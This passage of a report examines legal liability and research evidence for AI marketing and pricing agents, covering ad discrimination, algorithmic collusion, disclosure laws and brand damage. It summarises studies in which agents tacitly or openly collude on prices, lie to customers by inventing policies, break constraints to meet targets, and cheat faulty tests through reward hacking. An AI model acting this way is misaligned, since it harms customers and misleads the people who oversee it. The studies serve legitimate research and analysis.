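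The label also made a large difference. The audience for a hair-product advertisement was 60% to 65% Black with no label, 55% to 60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43% to 44% Black when it was labelled as housing. Meta's voluntary version for jobs and credit was evidently much weaker than the version for housing, which a court could enforce.

Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the target. Because the settlement counts showings, not people, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Meta could also miss the target on its largest campaigns and still comply. If housing advertisements vary in size as much as political ones do, the 19% allowed to miss the target on race could account for 79% of all showings. The study does not show that Meta did this. The researchers' simpler method, which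 splits the budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. A future plaintiff could cite it as a less discriminatory alternative.

According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to run through 27 June 2026. The agreement restricted Meta only during that term, and the government promised not to bring a related lawsuit before it ended. The government can now bring one, but it currently has little interest in disparate impact.

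Private plaintiffs have turned to local law. In July 2025 a Washington, D.C., judge refused to dismiss a claim by the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, that Meta steers advertisements for colleges by race. Brody (2025), who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, explains in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that the court allowed claims of both intentional discrimination and discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact. It also allowed a consumer law claim, because Meta tells users that it shows them what is relevant to them as individuals. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The consumer claim may be more useful to other plaintiffs, since it could survive even if courts cut back disparate impact.

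The European legal term for the same idea is indirect discrimination. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by gender.

### Matching prices without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so price-fixing requires an agreement between at least two parties. Two petrol stations on the same road can legally charge more than they would in fierce competition if each only watches the other's signs and reacts. Courts could hardly order a business to ignore its rival's prices. Customers pay too much either way, so the rule has always depended on independent sellers finding it hard to keep prices high without an agreement.

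Collusion may be easier for pricing agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the evidence to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, who had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs tried prices, recorded the profits and gradually learned to charge more than the competitive price. They needed very long training, which made them an unlikely threat to real shoppers. Fish and colleagues later tested agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents also reached high prices, but much faster and without being told to collude.

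The theory behind this is a calculation about patience. Suppose each of two sellers earns £100 a week while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns £140 that week, but the other then retaliates and both earn £80 a week from then on. Let δ be how much a seller values a pound next week compared with a pound now. Keeping the price high pays if

δ ≥ (140 − 100) / (140 − 80) = 2/3.

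A seller with a δ of 0.8 keeps its price up, and one with a δ of 0.5 undercuts. The threat also works only if each seller can see what the other charged.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how patience and data about a rival's past prices affect the prices agents set. The agents were built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level and explained their choices as a way to avoid a price war. Two impatient agents charged roughly the competitive price. A patient agent facing an impatient one raised prices by only 10%, and when one agent had less data about its rival's past prices,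 the increase was 7%.

Other differences had mixed effects. An agent paired with one of the older learning programs kept prices only 2% to 8% above competitive levels. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely helped customers, because the smaller model followed the large one's lead and prices rose 21%. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, more than two did, but five raised them by only 3%.

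These were simulated markets with a few sellers, and the researchers acknowledge that there is not yet large-scale public data on how such agents set real prices. The nearest field evidence comes from older software. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations earned higher margins from algorithmic pricing only where all their local competitors had adopted it.

The results from Keppo and colleagues are somewhat reassuring for retailers that buy different agents and set different targets. But a popular vendor may sell the same agent, with the same default settings and market data, to every purifier shop in a country. That would recreate the conditions under which prices rose most, without any agreement between the shops. A retailer can at least tell its agent not to coordinate, since such instructions affected behaviour in further tests with another model.

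The law applies more easily to shared pricing tools than to separate agents that learn the same behavior. California's Assembly Bill 325, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. It would still not cover two shops whose separate agents learn to match each other's prices.

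The EU and the UK also prohibit "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent member agencies a message capping discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove the agencies knew of it. If an AI agent reads such a message and no employee does, a court would have to decide whether the business knew.

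According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the CMA applies the cartel ban to algorithms that a business operates. In March 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into whether hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics company. Pinsent Masons compares such sharing to a cartel risk. Open collusion would be much easier to prosecute. Agents have proposed it in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, by emailing rivals to suggest fixing prices.

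### When knowledge changes the penalty

A company can be liable under section 5 without knowing it broke the law, but its knowledge can affect whether the FTC can fine it. For a first breach, the FTC can generally order the company to stop but cannot fine it. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation (the rate set in January 2025) if the company broke a specific FTC rule and knew or should have known that the rule prohibited what it did. It can also seek penalties from a company that knew the FTC had already ruled the practice unlawful. In April 2023, the FTC sent about 670 companies a notice about unsupported product claims so that it could later prove they had this knowledge. A purifier seller that received the notice and then let an agent invent test results would be much more exposed to fines than a seller that did the same without having received it.

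Damages for unlawful calls can also triple, from $500 to $1,500 each, if the business acted knowingly. It could therefore owe up to $15 million for the 10,000 calls if an employee noticed the agent dialling and left it running for days. In UK criminal law, a business prosecuted for a misleading advertisement can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. The careful retailer could use that defence in a criminal court but not against the CMA's civil powers.

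Fraud requires knowledge or intent. American wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and the UK's Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and knowledge that a statement is, or might be, untrue. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit it. However, an employee or another person acting for the organisation must have committed the fraud. An AI agent is not a person, so the new offence does not apply if no human was dishonest.

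### Labels for AI-made advertisements

Disclosure duties are newer, and only one of the two most important laws makes them depend on knowledge. The other, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, imposes two duties regardless of what a company knows. The company that provides a generative system must mark its output in machine-readable form. The business that uses the system must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video of existing people, objects, places or events. A convincing picture of the purifier clearing smoke from a room might count as a deepfake. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed other parts of the Act, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

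The EU amended the timetable just before it took effect. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation, dated 27 July 2026, gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with some allowance for smaller firms.

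AI-written text needs a visible label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, it doesn't need one if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most advertisements for purifiers will not need a label. Health advice that an agent publishes to attract customers might be covered, and it would then legally require a label if no person had reviewed it.

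New York requires a conspicuous disclosure when a visual advertisement features a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated person who is not recognisable as anyone real. The law took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers any company whose advertisements reach New York consumers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). The duty to disclose falls on whoever produces or creates the advertisement, but only if they have actual knowledge that the performer is in it, as Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains. A retailer whose agent generated a synthetic customer without anyone seeing it could argue that it lacked this knowledge, and the argument gets stronger as the retailer automates more of the campaign.

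New York's penalties are small, at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. But Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the law does not define a single violation. If each version of an advertisement counts separately, an agent that makes hundreds of versions could trigger large total penalties. California's SB 1050 had cleared committee by early July 2026 and contained no knowledge requirement at that stage, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*.

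In July 2026, Google began offering advertisers a setting for AI labels, and it may label some output of its own tools automatically. *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) warns that using the setting does not guarantee compliance with any particular law, so advertisers still have to work out which ads need a label.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Mental element | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
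|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertising (US, FTC Act section 5) | None for an order; knowledge for most fines | Advertiser, and others who took part | $53,088 per violation (2025 rate) |
| Misleading advertising and prices (UK, 2024 Act) | None for civil fines | The business selling | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Misleading advertising (EU, 2005 directive) | None | The business selling | Varies by country; for coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected |
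| AI-voice marketing calls (US, 1991 Act) | None; knowledge can triple damages | Caller, and often the business it calls for | $500 per call, or $1,500 |
| Marketing emails and texts (UK, 2003 regulations) | None | Whoever sends or instigates them | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Housing advertisements (US, Fair Housing Act) | Intent or unjustified effect | Whoever's policy caused the disparity | Damages, plus a civil penalty ($115,054 for a first violation in 2022, since raised) |
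| Job advertisements (US, Title VII) | Intent or unjustified effect | Employer, and possibly a vendor acting as its agent | Back pay; up to $300,000 more per person if intentional |
| Credit advertisements (US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Intent, under the disputed 2026 rule | Lender | Actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 per person, with a separate cap for class actions |
| Price-fixing (US, Sherman Act section 1) | An agreement | Each participant | $100 million for a company, or twice the gain or loss; 10 years in prison for a person |
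| Price-fixing (UK and EU) | An agreement or concerted practice | Each participant | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Shared pricing algorithms (California, AB 325) | An agreement or coercion | User or distributor of the algorithm | $6 million criminal fine for a company; $1 million civil penalty per violation |
| Wire fraud (US) | Intent to defraud | The person or company that committed it | Generally 20 years in prison, plus fines |
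| AI labels (EU, AI Act Article 50) | None | Provider for marking; business using the system for visible labels | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Synthetic performers (New York) | Actual knowledge | Whoever produces or creates the advertisement | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation |

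## Do agents told to raise sales become deceptive?

Most marketing rules apply whether or not anyone meant to mislead, so an advertiser's legal risk depends largely on how often its agent makes false claims. The air-purifier retailer asked its agent to raise sales, without asking it to lie. In experiments, some AI models start misleading people when given such a goal, while others almost never do. Most of this evidence comes from simulations. A large trial with real shoppers found few false claims, but the agent's vendor ran it, and software filtered much of what the agent wrote.

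### What the target leaves out

The retailer wants profit over several years, which nobody can measure on the day an advertisement runs. The agent therefore works towards a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the business wants. Sales per pound spent is a reasonable proxy most of the time, because an advertisement that sells more purifiers usually earns more money. The proxy fails when the agent raises sales in a way that costs the business more elsewhere than the extra sales earn.

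Exaggeration can look successful to a sales agent because its costs come late. The platform records a sale within minutes or days, but a refund may take weeks and a fine more than a year. A disappointed customer who buys from another shop next time leaves no record. By the time the refunds arrive, the agent has already moved the budget towards the advertisement that caused them.

Some software that writes advertisements is trained on clicks rather than sales. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a text generator with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. Meta collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text, recorded which of each pair drew more clicks, and used the results to train a second model that scores new text. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation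 via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar goal of drawing more clicks than the text a person wrote for the same item. People click before they buy, so a score based on clicks can't reflect refunds. It also doesn't penalize a false sentence that people click on, though the resulting text isn't necessarily false, since clear writing attracts clicks too.

Developers can add other goals to the score, but adding one can worsen results on another. When developers added a reward for sales to *RELATE* (2026), another system for writing advertisements, some measures of text quality fell. A further reward for variety made the text more varied, but the sales measure then improved more slowly. These quality measures did not test honesty.

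A proxy can fail without anyone, including the agent, intending it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 agents, using the same model with different instructions, solved arithmetic problems. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. After 25 rounds, the agents were writing about half as much, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. Short answers were cheaper and usually worse, and the agents that gave them avoided bankruptcy. In another version of the market, where wrong answers cost money and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94%.

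A campaign agent may write dozens of advertisements and move money to the ones that sell the most. If exaggeration increases sales, the agent will keep funding the exaggerated versions, even if it produced the first one by accident.

### The purifier's accounts

Suppose the agent tests two versions of the purifier advertisement, one honest and one with the claim about viruses, and each gets 100,000 clicks. The figures are invented. The retailer makes £40 on each sale before advertising costs, which are the same for both versions. Each refund costs it £55, because it loses the £40 and spends £15 on postage and handling.

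| | Honest advertisement | Exaggerated advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 2,000 (2.0% of clicks) | 2,600 (2.6% of clicks) |
| Margin on those orders | £80,000 | £104,000 |
| Refunds | 100 (5% of orders), costing £5,500 | 650 (25% of orders), costing £35,750 |
| Repeat purchases | 400 (20% of orders), earning £16,000 | 130 (5% of orders), earning £5,200 |
| Result for the business | £90,500 | £73,450 |

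The agent has figures only up to the second row, where the exaggerated version is 30% ahead, so moving the budget to that version is the correct decision on those figures. After refunds and repeat purchases, the exaggerated version leaves the business 19% worse off than the honest version would have, before any fine.

The result depends on buyers discovering the exaggeration. If only 13% of the exaggerated version's buyers asked for a refund and everything else stayed the same, the two versions would earn about the same. If those buyers behaved like the honest version's buyers, exaggeration would earn £117,650, far more than honesty. This is a realistic possibility, because people soon notice that a purifier is noisy but cannot check at home whether it removes 99.9% of viruses. Exaggerating to raise sales would then also raise the retailer's long-term profit, and only the customers would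 lose. Improving the proxy protects a business from lies that its customers discover, but customers need some other protection from lies they don't discover.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less truthful. The study used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for the same product. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 shoppers, each of whom read two pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one.

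El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model only on the pitches that most shoppers preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict what the shoppers thought of each pitch. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and the researchers used GPT-4o, a larger model, to judge whether the pitches were misleading.

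| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

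The paper's summary combines results from two training methods when it reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose 6.3 points and its misleading pitches rose 5.7%. With text feedback, its sales rose 5.9 points and its misleading pitches rose 14.0%. "Sales" is also a generous term, because each simulated shopper had to buy one of the two products. The gain measures how far the trained model's share of those choices rose above half.

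The absolute numbers are small. A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% means about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. When El and Zou ran the judge three times on the untrained Llama's pitches, the number it marked as misleading varied from 18 to 26, so four extra pitches could easily be noise. Qwen became more misleading but sold almost no better, so its false claims can't have helped sales much.

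The evidence that misleading pitches increased after training is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misleading pitches increased in all eight comparisons across the two experiments. The clearest increase was for Llama with text feedback in the second experiment, from 2.44% to 3.58%, where every count after training was higher than every count before it.

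The models had instructions to sell the product "while staying true to the provided description". But one trained model advertised a Garmin watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the description did not mention silicone. The case may well have been silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim, just as the purifier agent had no test result.

El and Zou also showed pairs of descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result and reasonably answers the objection that simulated shoppers are nothing like real ones. However, it confirms only that the training made the text more persuasive. The 38 participants were not asked to spot false claims, and they never received the products, so they could not be disappointed by them. A separate human check of the AI judge covered only 20 sales pitches,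 and the verdicts matched on 18.

A low rate of misleading pitches could still matter in a campaign. At 2.28%, about one pitch in 44 would be misleading, and a single purifier campaign might produce roughly 44 pitches. If the misleading pitch sold best, the agent would give it more of the budget, and far more than 2.28% of customers might see it. El and Zou did not test this shift in budget.

### Newer models and tempting targets

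If the retailer also scores the agent on keeping refunds low, the agent has a reason to write more accurate advertisements. But if it answers customers' messages, it can also improve its score by telling people they are not entitled to a refund.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether 18 models, many of them much newer than El and Zou's, would deceive customers when a business goal favoured it. The models acted as customer-service agents in disputes over refunds, subscriptions, insurance claims and similar matters. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They scored only the cases it answered correctly, so that they would not mistake ignorance for lying. They then gave the model a private business goal that favoured refusing the customer, but did not tell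 it to lie.

On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these cases, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most 1.6% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39%, depending on how trusting the customer was, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52% to 54%. The most common tactic in most areas was to invent a company policy.

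These results partly answer the objection that El and Zou used small models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two they trained, lied in about half of these cases, so it poorly represents the best models of 2026. But GPT-5.4-mini never lied, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the worst of the 18, is one of the newer ones. How a company trained its model seems to matter more than the model's size or age.

The researchers also trained a few open-weight models. Rewarding honesty reduced lying, but rewarding outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase it. This is evidence against the claim that commercial training reliably makes models deceptive, but the experiments were small and the customers were again simulated. Another AI model judged the conversations, though it had to quote the agent's exact words to count a lie.

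*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found a similar spread when 12 models had to meet performance targets. They broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, with most models at 25% or higher. Some later judged their own actions unethical. An advertiser can therefore reduce its risk considerably by choosing a different model, and a court deciding whether the advertiser chose its vendor carefully might consider whether it checked results like these.

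Instructions can also affect whether agents deceive customers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI sellers that knew better than their customers which service the customers needed, as car mechanics do. Sellers given no objective or told to be self-interested planned to provide the cheap service and charge for the expensive one. Instructions to care about other people's interests eliminated this fraud. A liability rule stopped sellers from providing too little service, but it didn't cover overcharging, and sellers without those instructions still overcharged when they could.

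### Vending machines that compete by email

Researchers built each of those tests around a particular temptation, but in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, temptations arise in the course of business. Typically, four agents run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices, and can email or trade with the others. Each agent is instructed to run its business profitably, with no mention of honesty or deception.

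*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, which involved 13 models. An AI judge classified the emails, and software compared their factual claims with the simulator's records. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Of these, about 65% contained false factual claims, and about 21% proposed or hinted at collusion.

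All of these emails went to other agents running rival businesses, so the 12.6% is more relevant to a campaign agent that negotiates with another company's agent, for example over the price of stock or a joint promotion. It is not an estimate of how often an agent would mislead a shopper.

The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 65% higher if the business it was writing to had recently sent it one, and 58% higher if the agent was low on stock. Either increase would turn a 12.6% chance into roughly 19%. The link with the other business's conduct held in every check the researchers made, but the link with low stock became weaker and statistically uncertain when other AI judges classified the emails. Both links are correlations and may not be causal.

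Falling revenue, the condition most like a missed sales target, had no detectable effect, but only 196 emails had enough data for that test. Li and colleagues also found that more capable models, meaning those that earned more when running a business alone, were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and that stronger agents did not single out weaker ones. Companies therefore may not get a more honest agent by buying a more capable one.

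Many of the false claims look more like carelessness than lying. Agents made 137 false statements about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day. The agents' reasoning was available for 218 of the flagged emails. It confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33 of them, and in none of those classed as false claims. However, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. They also found 69 emails that had passed as harmless even though the reasoning showed the agent knowingly misrepresenting something.

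Using an AI judge is a smaller problem here than in *Moloch's Bargain*, because software checked many of the facts. AI judges from two other companies put the misaligned share at 11.5% and 10.4%. The human check was weak, because a single researcher labelled only 50 emails. The judge caught only four of the seven emails that the researcher considered misaligned, so the true rate may be higher than the judge's 12.6%.

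### Agents that learn from what worked

A campaign agent may keep notes on past advertisements or revise its own instructions after seeing the sales figures. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied this kind of learning in agents that competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, who chose a winner based only on the agents' statements. It also played an auditor with access to the truth. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

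A single rewrite had a large effect even when the instructions did not mention deception. The share of contracts GPT-5 won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. For Qwen3-Max-Preview, these shares rose from 8% to 44% and from 52% to 68%. The other four models also won more contracts and deceived more often.

The agents were misleading the client from the start, however, so competition did not make honest agents deceptive. Depending on the model, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood before any rewriting. Win rates also rose far more than deception did, so the agents probably learned other ways to persuade the client.

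Ying and colleagues told some agents to look for honest strategies, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. But the auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from it than when it had no such guidance, even though fewer of its turns contained one, so it is hard to know how honest its winning bids were. The experiment also had the same flaw as the purifier's sales target, since the agent received its score before the customer could judge what they had bought. The client never found out whether the winner could do the work.

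Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to teams of agents. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the rules forbade writing code just to pass it. One OpenAI model broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents broke it after a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

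Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Behavior again varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

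Vaid tested only programming, so any parallel with advertising is a guess. But if a vendor's agents shared a library of the best-selling advertisements from all its customers, high sales would mark the virus claim as a success, much like the "accepted" label, and agents working for other purifier shops might copy it. The example could stay in the library even after the original retailer took its advertisement down. Deleting the entry, or attaching a warning that explains what was wrong with it, would be an easy precaution.

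### Evidence from real shoppers

Field evidence is scarcer and more encouraging. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to a similar chatbot using GPT-5.2, to no chatbot or, on 20 of the sites, to human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot.

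This did not come with the problems in the purifier example. Customers returned 4.0% of orders on the Javo version of the sites and 4.1% on the version without a chatbot, and complaints did not rise either. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 chatbot's. If Javo gave about four replies in each of its 452,000 conversations, about 2,700 of its replies still contained unsupported claims.

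Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review. The chatbots also had hard limits. Software checked prices, discounts and policy statements against each site's data before customers saw them, and health claims on beauty and food sites had to come from the product's own data. A similar limit would have stopped the claim about viruses. During the trial, a chatbot still had to be paused on two sites after unauthorised discount offers.

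A laboratory test of Javo suggests that training an agent with less restraint can slightly improve its selling but make it worse at following policies. Javo's normal training included examples that taught it not to invent claims or discounts. A version trained without those examples scored 7.13 out of 10 at selling to simulated customers, compared with 7.01 for the normal version. On a separate test of following a shop's policies, it scored 58%, compared with 73% for the normal version and 65% for the original model before any sales training. A developer that looked only at the sales score would have chosen the version that was worse at following policies, for a gain of less than 2%.

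Tannenbaum cites two earlier field studies with mixed results. In a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues, a chatbot on a large international shopping platform raised sales by 16.3% without worsening returns or ratings. In a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. An agent that learned only from sales and could choose whether to disclose that it was software would have a strong incentive not to. Javo identified itself as AI in its greeting and still raised sales, so disclosure may reduce sales less than it did in 2019.

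Neither the Javo trial nor Fang and colleagues' study tested an agent that writes its own advertisements, moves the budget to the best sellers and works without filters. Returns and complaints, their main evidence that customers were not misled, are also weakest as evidence for claims like the one made for the purifier. They would reveal a sofa in the wrong colour, but a customer who wrongly believes that a purifier is removing viruses has no reason to send it back.

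## What brand damage costs and who bears it

Brand risk is the chance that a campaign lowers the trust or regard on which later sales depend. An advertisement that shows a bicycle with handlebars growing out of its saddle can cost a business money even if no regulator takes an interest, because people who laugh at it may think less of the company. Customers can see this mistake for themselves, unlike an air purifier's failure to remove viruses.

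An automated campaign can harm a business by misrepresenting the product, offending people or looking artificial, running beside unsuitable material, or wasting the budget. Misrepresentation can lead to refunds and lawsuits. Wasted spending at least leaves an invoice the advertiser can dispute. Offence and bad placement mostly reduce later sales, and the business may never be able to prove by how much.

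### REI's bicycle

In June 2026 REI, a member-owned American outdoor retailer, ran an Instagram advertisement for a bicycle from the French brand Van Rysel. The advertisement showed the bicycle with a second set of handlebars on the saddle, a missing crank arm and unreadable lettering on the frame. According to PPC Land (2026), the advertisement began running around 15 June. REI removed it on 22 June, the day Fast Company reported that people were mocking it.

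REI said that Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI personalisation tool, which altered a photograph supplied by Van Rysel. TechSpot reported that Van Rysel confirmed the original came from its own shoot and said it had not made the later images. Amity Rockwell, the model in the photograph, complained that the software had changed her face as well as the bicycle. Shopifreaks' *REI gets roasted over an Instagram ad* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment, so REI is the only source for the claim of automatic enrolment. REI apologised and left the programme.

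The Interline says it is very likely that nobody at REI or Van Rysel saw the picture before it ran, and points out that such an alteration breaks REI's own published rules on accurate product claims. Not having seen the picture beforehand is a better excuse for the first day it ran than for the seventh, because anyone at REI who looked at the live advertisement would have noticed the handlebars.

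One Reddit post accusing REI of abandoning its environmental principles gathered nearly 960 upvotes, and PetaPixel's *Cycling Brand is Mocked Over AI Image of Handlebars* (2026) quotes a commenter who called AI slop "a brand killer". But upvotes don't measure lost sales, since some of the people who mocked the advertisement had probably never shopped at REI and others may have kept shopping there. REI has apparently published no estimate of lost sales or members. Van Rysel may have suffered too, since it supplied a proper photograph and got an advertisement that didn't show its bicycle.

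### Snag Tights, Finji and True Classic

The British brand Snag Tights had a more serious complaint, because the alterations contradicted its values. It casts models of many sizes and says it never uses generative AI in its creative work. Parisi (2026), in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, reports that Meta's software made some of Snag's models thinner, replaced Black models with white women and gave one woman three legs. Customers complained to Snag, which told them on Facebook in February 2026 that the strange advertisements were not its work.

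Accounts of the case differ. Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* quotes Snag's chief executive, Brie Read, as saying that the alterations began the previous summer, but in Parisi's article she first noticed them around January 2026. Snag said that it had opted out of every AI feature it could, but that part of its budget was still spent on testing AI versions. A Meta spokesperson replied that the tests use a small share of ad impressions and that advertisers can opt out at any time. Marketing Brew reports that Meta then turned off the testing for Snag's account, while Parisi reports that Meta told Read it had turned the feature off for all advertisers. Parisi's version is hard to reconcile with REI's experience four months later, unless a different tool altered the bicycle.

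Snag is considering moving some of its spending to Reddit, TikTok, Substack and podcasts, but TikTok may not be much safer. In February 2026 the video game publisher Finji accused TikTok of running an AI-altered advertisement that turned a Black character into a "racist, sexualized" figure, according to Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads*. Finji had switched off TikTok's AI settings. TikTok pointed to a separate catalogue format and offered an opt-out without guaranteeing approval (Outlook Respawn's *Finji Alleges TikTok Ran Racist GenAI Ads Without Consent* (2026)).

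True Classic is an American clothing company that sells mainly to men. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta's tools had replaced one of the company's best advertisements, which showed a young man, with an AI-generated image of an older woman in an armchair. True Classic has not published any resulting loss, and it still runs hundreds of advertisements on Meta and elsewhere.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how often this happens. Ashley Banks of the agency Iced Media, an official partner of Meta and TikTok, told Parisi she had seen no other AI advertisements go out without the advertiser's consent. But The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that all eight advertisers and agency executives Business Insider later interviewed described cleaning up after Meta's AI as routine. One executive said a bug that switches AI features back on had affected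 most of their 15 clients using Meta.

In each of these cases, a platform's own tool reportedly changed or replaced an advertisement. There seems to be no comparable public case in which an advertiser's own agent caused the damage. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence that these agents are safe, because they are still new and companies have little reason to publicise mistakes they can't blame on a platform.

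True Classic has also used an agent of this kind, Triple Whale's Moby. At first people had to approve the changes Moby recommended, then the company gave it full control of one campaign with about 10% of total spending. Triple Whale's *True Classic and RealEyes Digital drive 36% higher ROAS* reports that within a week this campaign earned 36% more sales per dollar of advertising than those run by hand. Moby now helps to manage more than $3 million of spending a month. These results come from the vendor, which did not describe a randomised comparison, and sales per dollar does not show whether customers thought less of the brand.

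### Bad placement and wasted budgets

Advertisers had trouble with ad placement long before AI agents. In 2017 the UK government and several large companies suspended their YouTube advertising after The Times found advertisements running on extremist videos. An agent told to find cheap clicks could make the problem worse, because ad space that other brands avoid tends to cost less. A block list that the platform enforces would prevent this, but Meta's default setting lets some spending go to placements the advertiser has excluded.

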